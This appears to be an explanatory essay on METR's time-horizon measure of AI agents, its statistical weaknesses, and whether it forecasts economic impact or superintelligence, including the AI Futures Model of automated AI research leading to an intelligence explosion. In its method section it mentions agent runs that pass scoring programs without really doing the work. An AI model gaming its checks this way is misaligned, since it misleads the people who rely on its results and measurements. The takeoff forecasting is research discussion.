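# Does the Length of Software Tasks AI Can Complete Predict Economic Impact Better Than It Predicts Superintelligence?

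## What the time horizon measures and what it is asked to predict

The time horizon measures what AI agents can do, expressed in human working time. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor and a command line, to work through a task in many steps. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, and has continued to measure new models.

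The horizon of the best models has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the New York Times compared the chart of this growth to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that Jacob Steinhardt, writing about AI safety, compared it to the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. These comparisons fit two different uses of the chart, which are to predict how AI will affect output, profits and jobs, and to predict when AI will surpass humans at everything. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) used the horizon's doubling time as evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive.

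In the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) called long tasks a better measure of automation and economic outcomes, and complained that people in AI safety rely on the plot far too much when they revise their timelines. The post could be right about economic outcomes, timelines, both or neither. Judging it takes some familiarity with how METR arrives at its numbers.

### How METR builds the measure

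METR starts from a suite of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version released in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most come from HCAST, a collection of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. Five are larger research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, and 66 are short items METR wrote for the suite. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so a run either passes or fails.

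METR then times professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. It pays them to do the tasks as fast as they can under the same instructions the agent gets, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks that have no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate. The people it times are new to each task, so they are often slower than someone who already knew the code would be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running page of results, therefore compares them to new hires or freelance contractors.

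Next the agent attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and reviewers look for runs that satisfied the scoring program without really doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the logarithm of a task's human time into a probability of success. The model that METR uses is equivalent to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time of a task and *p* the chance that the agent passes it. METR estimates two numbers for each AI model: *h*, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the fraction is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any other success rate:

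$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the bracket equals one quarter.

For example, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Putting 137 minutes and 25 minutes into the second formula gives a *β* of about 0.8. With that value, GPT-5 should pass about two in three one-hour tasks and about one in four eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute, though METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring them would take a great many very short tasks.

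The 80% horizon is partly a by-product of the 50% horizon, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot bend separately at its top and bottom. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the measure's limitations that better performance on hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. In the original paper, the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons and grew at a similar pace.

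The "half the time" figure also averages over very uneven results. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon measures the hours of human work that an agent's successful run replaces, though many people take it to mean how long the agent can run unattended. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the person would. If an agent ran all night on a job that a person could finish in an hour, the extra time would not lengthen its horizon. The work also has to be a single task. A thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes the next problem.

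### How fast the horizon has grown

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Time Horizon 1.1 left that long-run figure unchanged, at 196 days, but lowered the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a little over four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

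| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR update, November 2026 | recent frontier models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on the period chosen. Some of the difference comes from changes to the tasks rather than faster AI progress. In moving to Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different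 distribution of difficulty. But the older suite also gave a shorter doubling time, 109 days, for models released since 2024, so at least some of the acceleration does not depend on the change of tasks.

By early 2026, AI agents were nearing the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 12 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the limit of an agent's ability, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and it had few left, so an interval this wide is to be expected. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, people had been timed on only five of those, and no task exceeded 30 hours.

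In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A month later METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It judged the results roughly in line with the trend, partly based on evidence that Anthropic shared.

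The November update was meant to fix this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also added more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment, and models did worse on these. According to figures from The Information cited by Faisal, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

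### How firm the numbers are

METR's own checks show that its estimate of any one model's horizon is uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by making the curves too shallow. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. Choices about method matter as much. When METR left out the tasks whose instructions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because this removed a handful of RE-Bench problems at which the model happened to be very good.

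Editing the record so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited performance is strictly better than the real one. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, it dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) estimated how this uncertainty affects the horizons. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either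 direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor, so the line on the chart shifts up or down but its slope doesn't change. Only an error factor that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could produce such an error, and the available data could not rule this out.

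In October 2026, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian asked whether equal steps on the chart mean equal steps in ability. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI models solved it. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their versions predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, by all twelve scores they computed.

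Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability directly, without converting them into human time, the rescaled points nearly coincided with METR's chart. This is reassuring about the chart as a record of ability, but less so about its units. For the new, longer tasks, they see no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line past 30 hours; it could flatten again or steepen.

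A firm doubling time in the past does not determine future progress either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The models fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues from the original data that a plateau is plausible. METR replies that the left half of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so fitting an S-curve before any slowdown appears can give wildly different ceilings. Measurements since then favor METR on the narrower point, because a time horizon of one work week and a doubling time under four months are hard to reconcile with a plateau at early-2026 levels, but they don't rule out a plateau at a higher level.

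The doubling time is also well established only for METR's definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with that of METR's human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. The horizon becomes the longest task at which an AI is more reliable than the testers. Defined this way, it doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

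### The outcomes to be predicted

"Economic impact" can refer to several outcomes, which need not move together. Revenue is what customers pay AI companies. Business use is the share of firms that use AI at all, which can rise while most of those firms use it very little. Productivity is output per hour worked. Employment and wages are what most people have in mind when they ask about "impact". Revenue could multiply while employment barely changes, so a claim that the horizon predicts economic impact means little unless it specifies which outcome.

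Superintelligence is the last in a series of AI milestones. The first is the Automated Coder. A leading AI company that had one would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that had to choose would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at every kind of intellectual work.

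Forecasters build models that use the time horizon to predict these milestones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions the AI Futures Model and a METR researcher's simpler version, which stops at near-full automation of AI research and development. The later milestones are less like METR's tasks. An Automated Coder would do much the same sort of work as the suite contains, but on longer projects with higher stakes. Superintelligence covers persuasion, scientific discovery and military strategy, for which the suite has no tasks.

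A forecast of which jobs firms can hand to agents next year depends on the level of the time horizon (whether it is really 7 hours or 12) and on whether those are hours of work a firm would otherwise pay for. A forecast of superintelligence depends much more on the slope of the trend, and on that slope holding far beyond the longest task METR has measured.

### What it would mean to predict better

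Suppose a forecaster knows the time horizon of today's best AI models and how fast it has been doubling. Would this help them predict revenue, business use, productivity or employment over the next few years more than it would help them predict the arrival of superintelligence?

One test of how well the horizon predicts an outcome is how narrow a range of outcomes a given horizon implies, with a narrower range meaning a better prediction. Revenue is in dollars and the arrival of superintelligence is a date, but we can measure both ranges in doublings of the horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue doubles each time the horizon does, and that a horizon of one work week could go with anything from $50 billion to $100 billion of revenue. That range is one doubling wide. Suppose also that one forecaster expects an Automated Coder at a horizon of one month and another expects it only at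 ten years. Those horizons differ by a factor of 120, which is nearly seven doublings.

A forecaster might know exactly which horizon an outcome requires and still get the date wrong, because the date also depends on how quickly the horizon doubles. Going from a work week of 40 hours to a work year of 2,000 hours takes between five and six doublings, which is about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling but more than three years at seven. An error in the horizon itself matters less, since being off by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by just over one doubling, or about four months at the current pace.

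Forecasters have had trouble predicting even the horizon. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she thought her guess was much too conservative, and by November the reported figure was around a work week, though on a different set of tasks.

I think the hardest test of the time horizon is whether it improves on predictions made from the date alone. Users of the chart rarely apply this test.

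The time horizon has risen so steadily that the date alone predicts most of its growth. Anything else that has grown steadily since 2023 will therefore track the horizon closely, whether or not longer horizons caused the growth. One test of whether the horizon adds information beyond the date is whether revenue growth speeds up some months after the horizon starts doubling faster. Another is whether, of two AI models released in the same month, the one with the longer horizon wins more customers. If neither happens, extending last year's revenue growth would predict revenue as well as using METR's chart.

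People can run all of these tests on the economic outcomes because companies report revenue, statistical agencies survey firms about their use of AI, and employment figures come out every month. Superintelligence has no such record, since nobody has built one. People can check a forecast of it only by examining the earlier milestones and the arguments that connect them. This makes the comparison lopsided and easy to misjudge, because the horizon may already have failed to predict employment, but it is too early for it to have failed or succeeded at predicting superintelligence.

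## The view that it forecasts economic effects better

No author seems to have argued the whole of this view. shash42 comes closest, but supports the claim that long tasks are a better economic measure only with a bracketed remark that labor laws often go by hours of work. Most of the post is about how little data METR's chart rests on. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite then contained 14 tasks of that length. shash42 thinks 14 tasks are far too few to support conclusions about AGI timelines. They are also too few to support an investment decision, and shash42 suspects that investors have relied on the chart for some large ones. So shash42 favors long tasks as an economic measure in principle, but doesn't trust METR's chart to predict either economic effects or AGI timelines.

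In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) considers a similar idea and mostly rejects it. Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability has meaningful units, then asks whether the time horizon makes more sense as a measure of usefulness than of intelligence. Labor is priced by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as productive. Lewis thinks this helps only a little, because the link between time horizons and economic effects looks loose. The rest of the case for this view has to come from writers who were mostly discussing other questions.

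### Hours of work as the unit

METR measures task length in hours of work, which is what employers pay for. A firm that knew how its wage bill was divided among tasks of different lengths could use METR's chart to estimate what share of the bill goes to tasks that agents might take over, which it couldn't do with a math exam score.

Some researchers already use the horizon in economic analysis. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software business, extends METR's trend to estimate when agents will reach horizons of a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40), a workmonth (167) and a workyear (2,000). It warns that these dates do not predict when agents will replace software products, and that a good fit to past benchmark results cannot show when customers will leave their vendors. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses human time to measure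 a task's potential value. The actual value depends on how much of the agent's work people must review and redo, so an agent that costs less per run can make the whole job more expensive.

In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak roughly calculates how much more paid work AI could do with a longer horizon. He assumes that the share of a job's tasks that take at least *T* hours is proportional to 1/*T*. Each doubling of the horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do. If the horizon doubles every six months, the automated share rises from half to 31/32, or 97%, in two years. Barak calls the assumption "not really justified" and points out that automation over the last 80 years has been slow and steady.

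This calculation counts tasks, but employers pay for hours, and counting hours changes the answer a great deal. Under the same assumption, there are half as many tasks of two to four hours as of one to two hours, but each takes twice as long. Both groups therefore fill the same amount of working time, and so does the group from four to eight hours. If the shortest task takes *a* and the longest takes *b*, the share of working time in tasks no longer than *h* is

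$$s(h) = \frac{\ln(h/a)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

Suppose tasks run from one minute to 2,000 hours. About 97% take less than 32 minutes, but they account for only 30% of working time. Tasks of up to 40 hours account for 67%, and each further doubling of the maximum length adds about six percentage points. If the length of tasks AI can complete grew exponentially, the share of paid work it could do would then rise at a steady rate. That looks more like the history of automation than Barak's 97% in two years does.

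*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, where the value workers produced rose linearly with the release date of the AI model they used. That fits the idea that each doubling of task length adds a fixed amount of value. It also means that release dates alone would have predicted the increase as well as METR's chart.

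However, the formula overestimates the current level of automation. The best agents now have 50% horizons of about a work week, but employers have not given them anything close to the two-thirds of all paid hours that the formula predicts. Reliability explains part of the gap. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. As an illustration, with the *β* of 0.8 estimated earlier for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies a 98% horizon of about 18 minutes, and tasks that short make up only a quarter of the working time in the example.

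Economic effects also depend on the type of work AI can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the current version of METR's original paper, says its tasks do not perfectly represent average intellectual work. Barak uses a model in which fully automating an industry that makes up a fraction *x* of the economy multiplies GDP by at most 1/(1 − *x*). The maximum gain is about 2% for software and about 42% for all cognitive labor. Forecasting GDP from time horizons therefore depends on horizons growing well outside software, unless AI also makes other industries more productive.

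Even a benchmark made of ordinary paid work can mislead. The research institute Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, while AI's economic impact remained muted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

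If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the economic effects by only about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Barak leans toward the view that the gap is constant. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict, so the chart may also overstate the speed of progress. That would weaken both forecasts, because the internal data come from the AI companies whose research forecasters of superintelligence expect AI to automate.

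The hours a task takes also don't determine what the work is worth. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, records the time a junior worker needs for each task and, separately, an estimate of its market price. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. This is odd if pay reflects hours and longer tasks are harder for AI, and METR has no explanation for it.

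METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes more human labor to fix.

### Digital workers and thresholds

When METR published its chart in March 2025, AI could already answer hard science and math questions but had automated little office work. Benjamin Todd argued that the chart explained why, since most valuable work does not consist of well-defined tasks that take an hour. People have to figure out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and keep projects going for weeks. Even getting a shelf installed involves choosing a place and a design, hiring a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the result.

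On this account, a chatbot makes one worker a little more effective. Agents that can complete multi-week tasks would be more like "digital workers" whom a manager could hire by the hundred. With some oversight, they could take on projects lasting years, since people can break those into pieces of a few weeks or months.

Barak describes a related threshold. People sleep, take breaks and share work, so they divide projects into pieces that fit into a day, a week, a month or a quarter. Each piece needs enough context for someone to do it separately, and a way to tell whether it succeeded. Barak believes even Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, broke the problem into intermediate results. Once an AI can do the longest of these pieces, it may be able to do the work of any combination of people for any length of time.

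Barak gives this as a reason the horizon might start to grow faster, or stop making sense as a measure. It also suggests a jump in economic value. A firm that can delegate only pieces of a project still has to pay someone to divide it up, explain each piece and fit the results together. If an agent can do the whole project, the firm saves those costs too.

Thresholds would make past economic data a poor guide, because effects could stay small for years and then arrive quickly. But they would also make economic effects easier to forecast than superintelligence in one respect. Firms already organize work by weeks and quarters, so a forecaster knows roughly where to look for a jump, while nobody knows what horizon would go with superintelligence. Todd expected multi-week tasks by late 2028, based on the slower trend of the time. Two doublings at the recent pace would take the horizon from one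 work week in November 2026 to a full work month in the summer of 2027. If large economic effects do not follow within a few years of that, the digital-worker argument will look much weaker.

However, an agent could pass the threshold on METR's chart without becoming a digital worker. When METR published its note on limitations in January 2026, the tasks behind its horizons were self-contained, though most tasks that take people months require collaboration. None involved a continuing exchange with a person. METR therefore could not say whether an AI with a three-year horizon would match an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works alone. The agents also didn't have to figure out what needed doing, because written instructions specified it.

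Todd accepts that AI does worse on messier tasks. But in METR's original data, AI improved on them about as quickly as on cleaner tasks, so Todd still expects digital workers to arrive, though later than the headline horizon suggests.

In the same article, Todd called the chart perhaps the most important piece of evidence for short AGI timelines, so he was not arguing that it forecasts economic effects better. If every AI researcher had ten digital engineers who could complete multi-week projects, the field's productivity could more than double, and faster AI progress could then produce better digital engineers. AI companies would care about the same threshold as other employers, for the same reason.

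### Work that no person could do

METR's scale measures tasks by how long people take to complete them, so a task beyond any human has no completion time to measure or even estimate. An AI that could finish every task people can, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon, and so would a far more capable AI. The scale therefore cannot be used to distinguish an AI that matches people from a superintelligence.

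Adam Scholl thinks the problem starts well below superintelligence. As a sanity check, Scholl asks in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) whether the measure helps explain why some people achieve more than others. Isaac Newton and James Watt were unusually productive, but Scholl cannot see how the "time horizon" of their minds would account for it. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard.

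Scholl's explanation is that tasks can be difficult in unrelated ways. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel takes enormous physical effort, ending a war may require persuading one stubborn person, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism takes scientific insight. Hours are a poor common measure of these kinds of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that even within METR's suite, the relationship between hours and difficulty is uneven.

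METR's tasks also had precise success criteria. Scholl argues that such problems tend to be easier, because someone who can state exactly what a solution must look like is often close to having one. Famous open problems in mathematics are an exception. AI companies can also train directly on tasks that a program can check, which makes AI look better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Scholl accepts that simple abilities will arrive before world-changing ones. But Scholl doubts that knowing when the simple ones will arrive helps much in predicting when the others will, and compares the attempt to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

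Readers of the post raised good objections. One questioned the test involving Newton and Watt. Working memory explains some of the differences in ability between people, but something else might limit performance in a species with vastly more of it. Similarly, a quantity that explains little about people could explain a lot about AI models. Another reader compared the trend to scaling laws, the regular improvement in language models' predictions as companies train larger models. These improvements accompany better performance on many useful tasks, although no theory implies that they must. Scholl also concedes that odd proxies sometimes work, as the abstract visual puzzles in Raven's Matrices do for human intelligence.

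A third reader argued that long tasks call for the abilities that research needs. The number of possible courses of action multiplies with every step, so an agent cannot finish a long task by trying everything. It has to plan, learn from what happens and abandon bad approaches while still pursuing the goal. This weakens the claim that the horizon is weak evidence about superintelligence, but how much depends on the tasks. Another commenter noted that some long coding tasks require several creative discoveries and others require none. If agents improve mainly on tasks that require none, a longer horizon is evidence of more persistence and better planning, but not of the ability to make discoveries.

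The example of Watt also makes Scholl's critique harder to use in favor of economic forecasts. The value of Watt's steam engine had almost nothing to do with how many hours he spent on it. If AI's largest economic effects come from inventions, the time horizon could fail to predict them for the same reason it could fail to predict superintelligence. The critique supports the view only when economic impact means AI taking over work that firms already pay people to do.

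### What the horizon leaves out

The date of superintelligence also depends on research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments worth pursuing, and on how much faster AI improves when more research effort goes into it. A time horizon measures neither. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update included tests of judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies have made their largest gains in coding and math, where a program can check the answer. They cannot easily train a model the same way to choose a research direction, because it may take a long time to find out whether the choice was good.

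Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But it gives a probability of just under 30% that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, so the forecaster clearly doesn't infer the date of automation directly from the horizon. Still, the forecaster raised that probability from around 15% at the same time as raising the forecast of performance on software tasks.

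Even the Automated Coder, the milestone closest to METR's tasks, is hard to date. METR points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050. The parameter is how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before, and there is little data on it. Forecasting superintelligence also requires estimates of research taste and the returns to research effort.

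Economic forecasts have a similar weakness. If the share of tasks that AI cannot do shrank as fast as Barak's horizon grows, it would fall by a factor of four each year. Barak calls this "arguably unrealistic" and suggests that a factor of 1.1 might be more reasonable. Going from half of the tasks automated to 31 out of 32 would take two years at the faster rate and 29 at the slower one. That 27-year gap is wider than the 22 years between 2028 and 2050, and it covers only the automation of tasks, not the effects on output, wages or jobs.

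## The view that it forecasts superintelligence, through automated AI research

AI companies may be the employers whose work most resembles METR's tasks. Building a new model takes a lot of programming, from writing experiments to keeping them running on thousands of chips. AI companies can also use a new model on their own code before customers can buy it, while a bank or a hospital may take years to change how it operates. So the first large effect of longer time horizons could be faster AI research. If that research produced much more capable AI, superintelligence might arrive before most of the economy had adapted to today's agents. The time horizon would then predict superintelligence better than it predicts productivity or employment.

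The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has developed this view most fully. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. The group's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that AI will probably master coding before any other field of similar economic importance, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace, would start in earnest with superhuman coders. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, likewise says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the group starts with coding because it wants to know when AI will automate AI research, and coding is the part of that research with a trend to extrapolate.

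### From the horizon to an Automated Coder

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, which replaced the group's original forecasts in December 2025. The model starts from METR's 80% horizons. METR plots horizons against release dates, but the AI Futures Model plots them against the logarithm of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. For example, using ten times the computation and software three times as efficient raises effective compute thirtyfold.

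The group avoids extrapolating by date because companies cannot keep expanding their chip spending and research staff at recent rates into the 2030s. This might slow the growth of time horizons, though help from AI itself could speed it up.

Next, the forecaster decides what 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need. Extending the trend to that horizon gives the effective compute required. One of the model's developers explained in the comments that the model uses the horizon only for this purpose. Another method could estimate the required compute instead, such as a comparison with the human brain's computing power.

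The model then estimates the share of coding tasks that AI can automate before that point. This share follows an S-curve, which the group sets to match current uplift and to reach 100% at the Automated Coder. More coding labor lets a company run more experiments, but with diminishing returns. By default, 100 times as much coding labor speeds up coding only tenfold, and the company still needs computing power for the experiments. The company uses what it learns to make its software more efficient, which raises effective compute and automates more coding.

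Choosing the required horizon is the least certain step. METR used one work month in its extrapolation, partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. For AI 2027, one forecaster's central guess was about six weeks and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland chose such a long horizon because he suspected that METR's tasks were so much easier than real work that an AI might need a very long horizon on them to handle real projects lasting a few months.

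In the newer model, Lifland required about 125 years, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, required three. Thomas Kwa of METR called both "complete overkill" for the point at which coding stops being the main limit on research. A forecaster can therefore accept all the data on METR's chart and still have very little idea which task length matters.

### From coding to superintelligence

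An Automated Coder would make research faster, but Lifland thinks even unlimited coding labor would speed it up by a factor of only about 15. The company would still have limited computing power for experiments, and its people would still have to choose which ones to run. The rest of the forecast depends on research taste. In the model, doubling taste doubles the value of the same experiments. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI matches the best human researcher's taste.

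Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends largely on how much each gain in software efficiency improves the AI's taste and how much more research the next gain requires. If each tenfold gain improves taste by a factor of 10<sup>*m*</sup>, and the next tenfold gain requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 10<sup>*β*</sup>, each gain takes 10<sup>*β*−*m*</sup> times as long as the one before. If taste improves fourfold and the research requirement rises threefold, each gain takes three-quarters as long as the last. If taste still improves fourfold but the requirement rises fivefold, each gain takes a quarter longer than the last, and progress slows unless the company adds computing power.

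With Lifland's median values, taste alone would not be enough, because each doubling of uplift would take about 20% longer than the last. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. The median simulation took about five years to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. Their estimates were shorter partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

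The group surveyed people about how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's. It then looked at how quickly AI had moved from median to top human performance in other fields. It also fitted the model to past AI progress to estimate how fast ideas become harder to find. These estimates don't directly use METR's chart.

The horizon could still provide indirect evidence about the later steps. Lifland reasons that if an Automated Coder arrives soon, it will have taken relatively little effective compute to build, and the remaining steps may take relatively little too. On this reasoning, a steep METR trend is evidence for the whole path to superintelligence. Kokotajlo is less sure, because if the Automated Coder arrives late, AI companies will by then have accumulated vast computing power, which could make the remaining steps very fast. On his reasoning, the trend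 may help predict only when coding will be automated.

### The April 2026 forecasts

The forecasts changed substantially in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

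Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The group added evidence from uplift and revenue in August, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again.

Kokotajlo reduced the figure from three years to one because seeing what AI could already do changed his mind about how good it would have to be. That may be good judgment, but the change did not come from METR's chart, so the chart does not explain the whole revision. The update also cites the growing popularity of coding agents and the confidence of some researchers at AI companies, though it gives the researchers' views little weight.

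The four-month doubling time may also be too fast for the horizon the model uses. *Beyond The Last Horizon* and the later model both use horizons at 80% success, while METR's headline growth rates are for horizons at 50%. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a post arguing that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, said that 80% horizons had risen rapidly until OpenAI's o3 and then gone back to a slower pace. Another reader noted that Opus 4.6 was far ahead at 50% but roughly on trend at 80%.

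Some of that difference may come from how METR fits its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that errors in task lengths tend to raise the best models' 50% horizons and lower their 80% horizons. Correcting for the errors might raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR considers anything from no change to a 50% increase possible.

The same post on horizon growth predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep up that pace once this training took up a large share of their computing power. Kokotajlo had leaned toward the same explanation in December. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling suggests the slowdown had not arrived by then, at least for 50% horizons.

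### The infinite-horizon argument

The group expects each doubling to take less effective compute than the last, even without counting AI's help with research. Its main argument relies on a natural interpretation of the horizon, in which a company should use an AI with a one-month horizon for coding tasks much shorter than a month and hire a person for much longer ones. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, because no task would be long enough to make hiring a person worthwhile. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI will exist some day, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

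Lifland also argues that someone who can manage a 100-year project would need few new skills for a 500-year project, because they already know how to plan, notice mistakes and abandon approaches that don't work. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks is the same fivefold increase but may require learning many different things. *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years, one stage at a time, changing his plans as he went. An AI that learned to work like this might quickly go from long projects to much longer ones.

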